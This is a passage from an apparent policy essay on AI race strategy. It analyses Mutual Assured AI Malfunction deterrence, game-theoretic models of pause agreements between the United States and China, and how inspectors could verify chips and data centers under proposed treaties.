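| When it has to happen | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Both sides' cities | Both sides' AI projects |
| What has to stay safe | The means of retaliation | The means of sabotage |
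| If deterrence fails | Nuclear war | Sabotage, or a rival with superintelligence |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π,

where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 0.1, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. If π is 0.9, it has to be worth only about 122. Submarines and other weapons that would survive an attack keep π low, so each side can afford to wait.

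The same paper argues that an AI race offers no such protection, because a follower cannot retaliate against a leader that already dominates it. So under MAIM, a state that waits too long loses its deterrent. Mazarr writes that this "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to succeed by attacking first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the two systems work differently. They say the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid and that the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program is a closer parallel. That parallel supports their point that states attack projects they fear. It gives less reason to expect stability, since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

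### A red line that rivals can recognize

Deterrence needs a red line, a limit that triggers a response when crossed. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, lists conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly.

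Abecassis doubts that a recursion meets these conditions. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. Training a model in ordinary programming also makes it better at building AI, whether or not anyone intends this. METR's finding in 2026 that AI had nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress supports his concern. By then AI was doing much of the work, but people were still involved, and the change had not happened on any single day.

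Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Governments could also clarify the limit through regular talks.

This reply is only partly convincing. A country can easily run its economy without coming close to attacking the American power grid, but an AI company moves toward a recursion simply by improving its products. If the line on recursion is vague, neither government knows how much ordinary progress the other will tolerate.

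Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for instance at the manufacture of advanced chips or the large concentrations of computing power that frontier development needs. Rivals can see a chip factory more easily than they can judge how much of a company's research is done by AI. But states would have to give up useful AI along with the dangerous kind, which makes them less likely to accept the line.

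### Detecting a recursion in time

Even a clear line is useless if a state learns too late that its rival has crossed it. Abecassis thinks a recursion might succeed before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say a recursion would take months or years in most projections, which would leave plenty of time to intervene. If it took only weeks, the time to respond might run out before spies had confirmed what was happening.

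The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could track a rival's progress at all. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that counting chips and data centers does not detect improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, surprised senior American officials when it appeared in January 2025. Work divided among many companies and sites is also hard to follow, and a state that fears sabotage may spread false information to look less advanced.

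Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. Arnold imagines China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, and American officials mistaking the purchase for a push toward superintelligence. Sabotaging it could start a needless conflict, but they might lose everything if they dismissed a real push as a cloud service.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a data center without revealing its secrets. They expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept such inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs to know when to carry out its threat before it can use the threat to demand information. He thinks a state could avoid this only by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks a lot like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with the spying they do anyway and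 add inspections later.

They also argue that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, since governments would spy and worry regardless. But a doctrine of acting on what they find makes their mistakes more dangerous. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's commentary on the proposal, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", as quoted in Mazarr's later essay.

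### Sabotage that works for long enough

Developers watch their training runs closely and save copies as they go, so Abecassis expects them to notice most interference and restart from a copy saved before it. Attackers would also struggle to reach enough of the hardware. In the war games he has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. He had not seen even physical attacks stop AI development altogether, although he admits his sample is small.

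A follower may only need to slow the leader. But in Gan's model, the follower could need about a year to catch up even if the leader stopped completely. A single act of sabotage would therefore have to do lasting damage, or the follower would have to keep sabotaging the leader without the leader finding a defense.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage because the supply chain for AI chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues also estimate that moving data centers underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and rivals could interfere before the work was finished. The argument is strong while frontier AI depends on a few huge data centers, but it would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many smaller ones.

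Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer this kind of deterrence to racing, but they also warn that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation they call "dangerously unstable". The proposal therefore depends on computer security staying weak enough for rivals to break in.

### Whether the punishment is severe enough

RAND's commentators also doubt that the threat would deter a determined state even if sabotage worked. A state that gives up its AI program under threat loses much the same thing as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

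Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and loses 5 by attempting it. If the only penalty is that the project fails, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 95 percent likely to succeed. If the state also loses 100 as punishment for a failed attempt, about a 48 percent chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. Abecassis also distinguishes denying a state its goal from punishing it for trying. He thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

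The objection overstates what a leader loses by halting. A leader that halts keeps its chips, its current models and its customers, while one that suffers a serious attack may lose them all. The difference is smallest for a spoiled training run, which sets the leader back little more than a halt would. So the mildest sabotage, though the safest to carry out, is also the easiest for a determined state to ignore.

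Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pressure is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money on defenses instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods. If it kept fortifying its project and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions. These would be real benefits, but slowing the state down would achieve less than persuading it not to race.

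### The will to carry out the threat

The side that is ahead may also think its rival is bluffing. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering sabotage would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation against a loss of power that might never happen. Governments now treat training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as an outrage, so most people would consider the threat illegitimate.

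Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence services already spy on their rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject RAND's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage would be self-defense.

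A threat to hack a project is much easier to believe than a threat to bomb it, but hacking alone may not stop a government that badly wants to win the race.

### Keeping escalation under control

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states would escalate slowly enough for their opponents to back down. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone knows who did it.

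That is true when sabotage is meant to stop a project, but not when it is meant as a warning. They also argue that early attacks can tell a rival that it has crossed a line. For this to work, the rival has to know that it was attacked, by whom and why. If its engineers blame a failed training run on a software bug, they will restart it. If they blame the wrong country, they may retaliate against it. A state that wants to send a clear message has to give up some of the secrecy that makes sabotage safe.

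A related danger, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that secret cyberattacks might leave one side weaker than it realizes, so that both sides enter a confrontation expecting to win. They add that the rules and habits that helped the superpowers manage nuclear crises took decades to develop and do not yet exist for advanced AI. A state that was losing ground might also hand more of its decisions about nuclear weapons to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with a system meant to launch its missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders.

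Arnold fears that the threat of sabotage could itself provoke an attack. If each side believes the other will strike as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike first. This danger is greatest if an attack could destroy a rival's ability to respond. Sabotaging an AI project would not normally do that, because the victim would still have its hackers and missiles.

### States that fear defeat more than catastrophe

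Many Americans in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red". Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials in an AI race to reason similarly, accepting a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control because they find falling behind unacceptable. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept only a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

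The earlier game theory example showed that a state that considers defeat as bad as a catastrophe will race whenever its rival does. Suppose winning is worth 10, a joint halt 5, and defeat and catastrophe both −20. If a joint race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth −11 and halting alone is worth −20. Under MAIM, such a state can instead try to stop its rival from winning without racing itself.

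The state could instead hold back and sabotage its rival. If success leaves both as well off as a joint halt would, an 80 percent chance of success makes this option worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. Sabotage is better than racing if it has more than a 36 percent chance of working. Adding a 10 percent chance that sabotage leads to a war as bad as a catastrophe lowers its value from 0 to only −2.

The best argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may be that it does not require leaders to worry much about losing control of AI. They only have to believe that they can keep their rivals from winning. A government like Trump's, which wants to win and thinks a catastrophe unlikely, might still hold back if it expected to lose its data centers by racing. But it would also have to believe that it could stop China. Otherwise, it would see the threat of sabotage as a demand to surrender.

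### What the threat does to a leader that halts

Under MAIM, a leader's project is no longer a target once rivals can see that it has halted, and the leader's own threat of sabotage can discourage a follower from going much further. This would loosen the limit that Amodei sets on pacing, because the leader would not have to restart as soon as the follower caught up. The halt could last as long as the leader could detect and stop a breakout by the follower.

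The United States might find it harder to monitor Chinese AI projects than China would to monitor American ones. Arnold thinks American AI companies are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a government that keeps its citizens under heavy surveillance. If he is right, China could verify an American halt fairly well, but the United States might miss a Chinese breakout.

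If the red line forbids only a recursion, a follower can openly advance until it is just short of one. Both sides would then be close enough to cross the line quickly. Abecassis's earlier line would stop the follower sooner, but only if both governments had accepted it before the leader halted.

A rival that suspects secret work may still attack a leader that has honestly stopped. Suppose one halted leader in ten is cheating, and a rival's spies raise an alarm about 90 percent of the cheats and 10 percent of the honest leaders. The chance that the leader is cheating is 50 percent after one alarm and 90 percent after a second, independent one. In the earlier test, an attack was worthwhile only if the rival was more than 75 percent sure that the project was continuing. Two false alarms would therefore be enough to make an attack seem worthwhile, and one honest leader in a hundred would face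 them.

The security that a halted leader needs against theft also makes it harder for a rival to check that the leader has stopped, and to sabotage it if it hasn't. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of security among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. Few companies would accept this, because it would leave their models open to theft as well as inspection. Inviting inspectors would work better, since the leader could show them what it was doing without weakening its defenses against foreign spies.

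Two 2026 proposals by RAND researchers would protect the leader differently. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He also wants the United States to watch its rivals' progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one side could suddenly dominate the other. Frelinger and Mueller propose a resilience strategy that is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

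If AI does advance gradually, these measures are safer than a standing threat of sabotage, but they would not stop a follower from overtaking a halted leader. A leader that promised not to interfere and also refused to fall far behind could halt only as long as its lead allowed, unless its rival also agreed to halt.

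## When an agreement to pause can hold

When two countries pause together, the gap between them stays the same, so the leader's lead does not limit how long they can pause, and both can use the time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, which is only slightly lower than if the leader alone halted for the same time. But a leader that halts alone has to restart after 12 months or let the follower overtake it, while a joint pause can continue, lowering the risk to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. However, if the first project to finish does not end the danger from the other, the 24-month joint pause still leaves a risk of 79 percent.

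A joint pause removes the fear of halting alone, but each side may be tempted to attempt a breakout, advancing in secret while the other stands still. The response window is the time a side has to act between detecting a breakout and the breakout becoming decisive. Gan instead measures the window from the day the breakout begins and subtracts the time the other side needs to restart its own program, so that side has to discover the breakout before the window ends.

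### Gan's agreement game

Gan's game covers a single review period, in which the two countries decide whether to keep pausing:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring.
3. Each country chooses to pause or to advance secretly, without knowing the other's choice.
4. If only one advances, the monitoring may reveal it in time. The other country then decides whether to restart or to go on waiting.

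In the main example, each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4. They share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
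|---|---|---|
| T: it advances while its rival waits | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R: both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Since T > C > R > S, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both would advance.

Monitoring helps only if a country that discovers a breakout would respond to it. Here it would, because R is greater than S, so joining the race late is better than letting the rival win. In general, restarting is worthwhile if

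(1 − p₂)χZ > c − d + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the value of control, Z, multiplied by the share χ that the country can recover by restarting and by the chance of surviving the race. The right side is the extra cost of advancing instead of pausing, c − d, plus the extra risk to the value of survival, Y, when two countries advance (p₂) instead of one (p₁). In the example, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8.

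The monitoring also has to be good enough to deter cheating. Let m be the rate at which it would uncover a breakout, so that m = 0.1 means an average wait of ten months. With a response window of w months, the chance of discovering a breakout in time is 1 − exp(−mw). A country that cheats gets R if its rival finds out in time and T if it doesn't. Honesty pays at least as well if

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

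The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and here it is 0.383. A shorter window calls for more monitoring.

Finally, the monitoring has to be cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. If it costs each of them η per unit, they will accept it only if

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

With η at 27, neither country will pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least ηξ/(C − R), which is 6.89 months. If these values differ between the two countries, the agreement must satisfy both conditions for each country.

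When the pause begins, the window is 12 months, so monitoring needs to produce only 0.032 findings a month to have a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats would gain 0.7 (the difference between T and C) if it isn't caught and lose 1.5 if it is.

This safety is weak, however, because a government that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Limiting its chance of success to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. A government that fears for its survival might not accept an agreement that relies so heavily on its rival judging the odds correctly.

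### Why the agreement weakens with time

The agreement stops research, but both countries keep adding chips, which can serve customers during the pause and power a breakout later. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats in the second year starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but does its own research faster because it has more compute.

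| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes the critical value of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter each other, but monitoring would cost so much that both would prefer to race, which has a payoff of 1. The gap between their best systems will not have changed by then, so a government that tracked only that gap would get no warning.

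A fixed time limit for detecting a breakout also goes out of date. Inspectors who need ten months to detect one are fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

Several changes would move the date at which the agreement fails:

| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed in months | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
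|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

In matched safety research, the follower does as much as the leader and lets inspectors check. In the scenario, this cuts the risk remaining after a 36-month joint pause by 32 percent. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The extra months disappear if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

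If monitoring costs half as much, the game stops applying at month 31.8, because a breakout after that could not succeed before the 36-month pause ends. If it costs twice as much, the agreement fails on the first day, because the follower would need more than the 12 months it has.

Political disputes could delay a restart, and even a short delay can shorten the time an agreement holds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If officials spent two months arguing over the evidence, the agreement in Gan's example would hold for less than a year. A leader that had moved its researchers to other work would lose even more time.

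A harsher response to cheating would help the agreement hold. If a cheating country also faced the sabotage that MAIM threatens, and its payoff when its rival discovered the breakout were 0 instead of 1, the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months. By Gan's figures, the agreement would then hold past month 30. This assumes that the threat is believable and that the sabotage does not start a war.

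### Rivals with similar amounts of compute

A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and no agreement can start. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

The United States and China are somewhere between these cases. At IFP's ratio of 16 to 1, the closest of Gan's cases is the one in which the follower catches up in 9.1 months, and the agreement holds until month 8.0. In another case, where the follower's research runs at 42 percent of the leader's speed, the agreement holds only until month 2.5. In this model, an advantage in compute therefore makes an agreement last longer, which is an argument for keeping export controls while an agreement is in force.

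A stronger leader can also reduce what the follower gains from cooperating. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control after a race instead of half, the agreement would fail at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. Gan does not connect this effect to the size of the lead, so the model can't be used to tell which of the two matters more.

If the countries are equal in capability as well as compute, any breakout immediately puts the cheating side ahead. How long an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. No agreement can start if six months of progress is enough, but one can hold until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months of progress.

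### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the values for survival, control and monitoring for illustration, and calls the resulting dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The catch-up times come from the scenario, but the 6.89-month threshold they must exceed comes from the chosen values. The more reliable result is that the window shrinks if compute keeps growing and nothing else improves.

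How fast it shrinks is uncertain. Gan's rate, a doubling every six months, means fourfold growth each year. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI's compute has been growing about 2.2 times a year, and that each further tenfold increase adds about a year to the time needed to build it. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a dollar buys more computing as chips improve, but Gan's rate may be too high for a long pause. Countries might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for research.

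The leader's window also matters, because the leader can cheat too. Gan fixes this window at 12 months, but if it shrinks as compute grows, the agreement can fail at month 12.4. Gan also counts the leader as defeated if the follower overtakes it during the pause, even though the leader in that scenario restarts and still finishes first. If only finishing first counted, a breakout by the follower would not be decisive.

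The agreement can fail if the race is either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. The chance of catastrophe in a joint race is 40 percent in the game and 80 percent in the scenario. At 80 percent, a country that discovered a breakout would at first rather keep waiting than increase the danger by restarting, so no amount of monitoring would deter its rival. After about six months of safety research, restarting becomes safe enough to be a believable threat, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is only 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little by pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately.

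The game also leaves out false alarms and renegotiation. False alarms would make an agreement harder to keep, while the prospect of renewing it could make cooperation easier.

The countries may race even when every condition holds. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country still does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. Joint racing therefore remains an equilibrium after they have signed and paid.

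### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In Gan's game, the only drawback of monitoring is that it uses up resources. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, however, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) regard the inspectors' budget as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race or a war. They think the serious drawback is that inspectors who can confirm that a state is disarming may also learn how to attack it.

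An agreement can therefore hold only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could allow more inspections.

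Iraq illustrates the problem. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to examine both. But the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections of these sites even after it had ended its weapons programs, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman reject the common explanation that Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it.

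Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could easily count them and a navy took years to build one. They did not limit air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how few military supplies it had left.

In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized it could not safely accept the same terms itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections for the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a forbidden type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

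These cases show that the conflict was real and worried governments, but not that it was always the main obstacle. Soviet leaders became more willing to accept inspections partly because they decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than vital secrets. According to New Books Network's page on her later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty from political change at home can make arms control possible.

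The theory also suggests that Gan's cost of monitoring could represent the harm from exposing secrets. In the main example, this cost uses up more than half of the gain from cooperating on the first day, which seems far too much for inspectors' salaries and equipment. If the cost does reflect exposed secrets, halving it would require inventing better ways to protect them, and a larger budget might not help.

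### What inspectors would see in a data center

A large data center is easy to see, but its use is hard to judge from outside, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking that the declared uses of AI chips are allowed, that a known data center has no undeclared uses, and that nobody has a hidden data center.

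To check the declared uses, inspectors have to identify the models, data and code involved, which are also the secrets a rival would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues note that known data center locations could inform enforcement. A list of those locations would also help anyone planning sabotage, and a state that feared an attack would see it as a list of targets.

Some proposals resemble the missile sensor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices attached to AI chips that could confirm what a data center had run, even if the center was used for government or military projects. Secrets can also be protected by location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

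Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify an agreement in six largely independent ways, using features built into chips, devices attached to chips, and information from people. Many of the technical methods do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat. Whistleblowers, interviews and spying need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

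Secret data centers may be harder still. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls them the most difficult challenge, especially once AI can do AI research, because a secret project would then need chips but few human experts who might reveal it. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and could probably trace much of the rest. That would leave around a million untraced, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Hiding even 100,000 top-end chips would be difficult, but inspectors could not rule it out.

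If inspectors could watch most of a country's chips, a breakout would be slower than Gan assumes, because Gan's follower cheats with its whole program. A follower that could use only a sixteenth of its chips would do its own research at a quarter of the speed. If it could still learn as much from the leader, it would take about 70 percent longer to catch up, by the simple version of Gan's formula. Good inspections would therefore lengthen the time available to respond, as well as improve the chance of discovering a breakout within that time.

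### A pause of several years

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause, far longer than any agreement in Gan's examples. A pause that long would need a longer response time from the start.

The online essay *AI Breakout Time*, from September 2026, borrows a method from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It proposes that an agreement cap AI capabilities based on breakout time, which is how long a well-equipped team would need to get from the cap to dangerous capabilities. Because AI speeds up its own development, the last stretch would take the least time. The essay recommends a breakout time of two to three years, so that the true figure is at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. If better methods leaked, the cap would fall.

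Gan's formula for equal rivals roughly estimates how long such a margin would last. If compute doubles every six months and the critical window stays at 6.89 months, a breakout time of two years would support an agreement for about 31 months, and a breakout time of three years would support one for about 46 months. A five-year pause would need a breakout time of about four years at the start.

One way to lengthen the breakout time is to start from less capable AI. The essay suggests destroying the weights of some of the strongest current models, including GPT-6. The companies that own them would lose a great deal. The breakout time would grow only if nobody kept a copy and rivals had no equally good model.

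Limiting chips as well as research would address the cause of the shrinking window. In Gan's model, catch-up time stops falling if compute stops growing, although better methods could still shorten it. Inspectors could also count new chips more easily than judge what researchers were doing. But countries would have to give up much of the ordinary use of AI that makes a pause bearable. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar tradeoff in the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have made limits on their armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military.

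## Proposed agreements between the United States and China

Since November 2025, three groups have published designs for an agreement led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous development while keeping most of the useful AI.

### Plan A, MIRI's draft and the hardwired pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 to slow AI development, which would otherwise have produced superintelligence in 2030, and then pause it from 2035 to 2040. During the slowdown, countries keep building data centers. The extra compute produces most of the progress, while the deal limits improvements to the algorithms by which AI learns.

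*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes a much stricter treaty. It would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a new model could use only about a quarter as much compute. People could keep using existing models.

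In October 2026 another group of researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Three of them, professors at Berkeley, described it in an opinion piece in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. One kind has an approved model's weights built into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want a chip that runs a single model when a better one will appear within months. A pause would remove that drawback. Countries would phase out the old chips as the new ones became plentiful.

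| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Rapid progress from 2029, then development from 2035 to 2040 | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Production of chips that can train frontier models |
| What stays allowed | Slower development until 2035, and new data centers | Existing models, small training runs, specialized AI such as self-driving cars | Running approved models, and declared research at shared sites |
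| Main checks | Oversight of large data centers, open research | Chip counts, inspections, interviews with researchers | A chip census, monitored factories and suppliers |
| After a violation | The race probably resumes | Diplomacy, then sanctions, then disruption of the project | The violator loses the benefits of future cooperation |
| How it ends | Superintelligence in 2040 | When safety research has proved itself, perhaps after decades | When policymakers decide, perhaps after a decade or more |

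The designs differ most in how long they expect an agreement to survive. According to one reader, Plan A expects the treaty to fall apart eventually, so it aims to slow AI only enough for safety research to get ahead. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until safety researchers had solved problems reliably for years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but because nobody knows how hard the problem is, they think it safer to prepare for a long halt and end it early.

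### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start counting AI chips at the factories. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors can get a total from TSMC's records, then follow the sales, ask owners to declare their chips, and visit the sites to check that the chips are there. To find chips that are still missing, MIRI's draft adds electricity records, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections on demand.

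This would catch a company that declared fewer chips than it bought, or a large shipment that disappeared, but it would be worse at finding chips that smugglers have resold several times. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. China would have to include any smuggled chips in an honest declaration, and so admit that Chinese companies had evaded American law.

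TSMC's records also leave out chips that China makes for itself. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. So inspectors would need Chinese factory records too, and the United States would have to trust those records.

How many missing chips would matter depends on what the agreement forbids. MIRI's draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. At half that speed, 16 would need two years to reach the draft's upper limit on training, but 1,000 would need only 12 days. A modest hidden cluster could therefore break the treaty, but it could not easily surpass the most advanced models. The Berkeley professors estimate that training a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra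 would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years.

Much of the work of counting AI chips could begin now, since researchers have already traced most of them to their owners. Finding the rest requires legal powers and cooperation between intelligence services that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary count because each country would assume that the other was hiding some chips.

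### Inspecting data centers and what they run

Inspectors who enter a data center can count its chips, see how they are connected, and compare both with the owner's declaration. Governments could allow such visits without any new technology. Inspectors would discover undeclared equipment, but even if the chip count were correct, they could not tell from it what the chips are doing.

The next step is to find out whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data for weeks, while answering a customer's question requires only a few chips. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips. They could also rerun a recorded sample of the work on a computer both sides trust, to check whether the declared model gives the same results.

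These checks would detect an ordinary training run disguised as customer service. Some newer training, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from its successes, is harder to recognize because most of the computing is spent running the model, much as it would be for customers.

MIRI's draft would give inspectors permanent physical access to the chips and later replace some visits with tamper-resistant devices, once engineers have developed them. Such technology was still at an early stage in 2025. Remote checks also fail if an owner refuses to install the necessary software, so inspectors would still have to know where the chips were.

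The hardwired pause would make this step easier, because inspectors would have to identify the type of chip and could worry less about what it was computing. But they would still have to watch the old chips until they were gone, and a very small training run on a single computer might never be detectable.

None of this shows what a permitted model is being used for, which has become a serious gap. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their draft focused on training, and that governments would also have to control the use of existing models once AI could do a substantial part of AI research. By November 2026, METR had found that AI was nearly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress. A treaty signed now would probably need those more invasive controls. The hardwired pause has the same problem, because an approved model built into a chip could still be used to find better ways to train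 its successor.

A government could try a simple version on its own companies first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for running models.

### Progress from better algorithms

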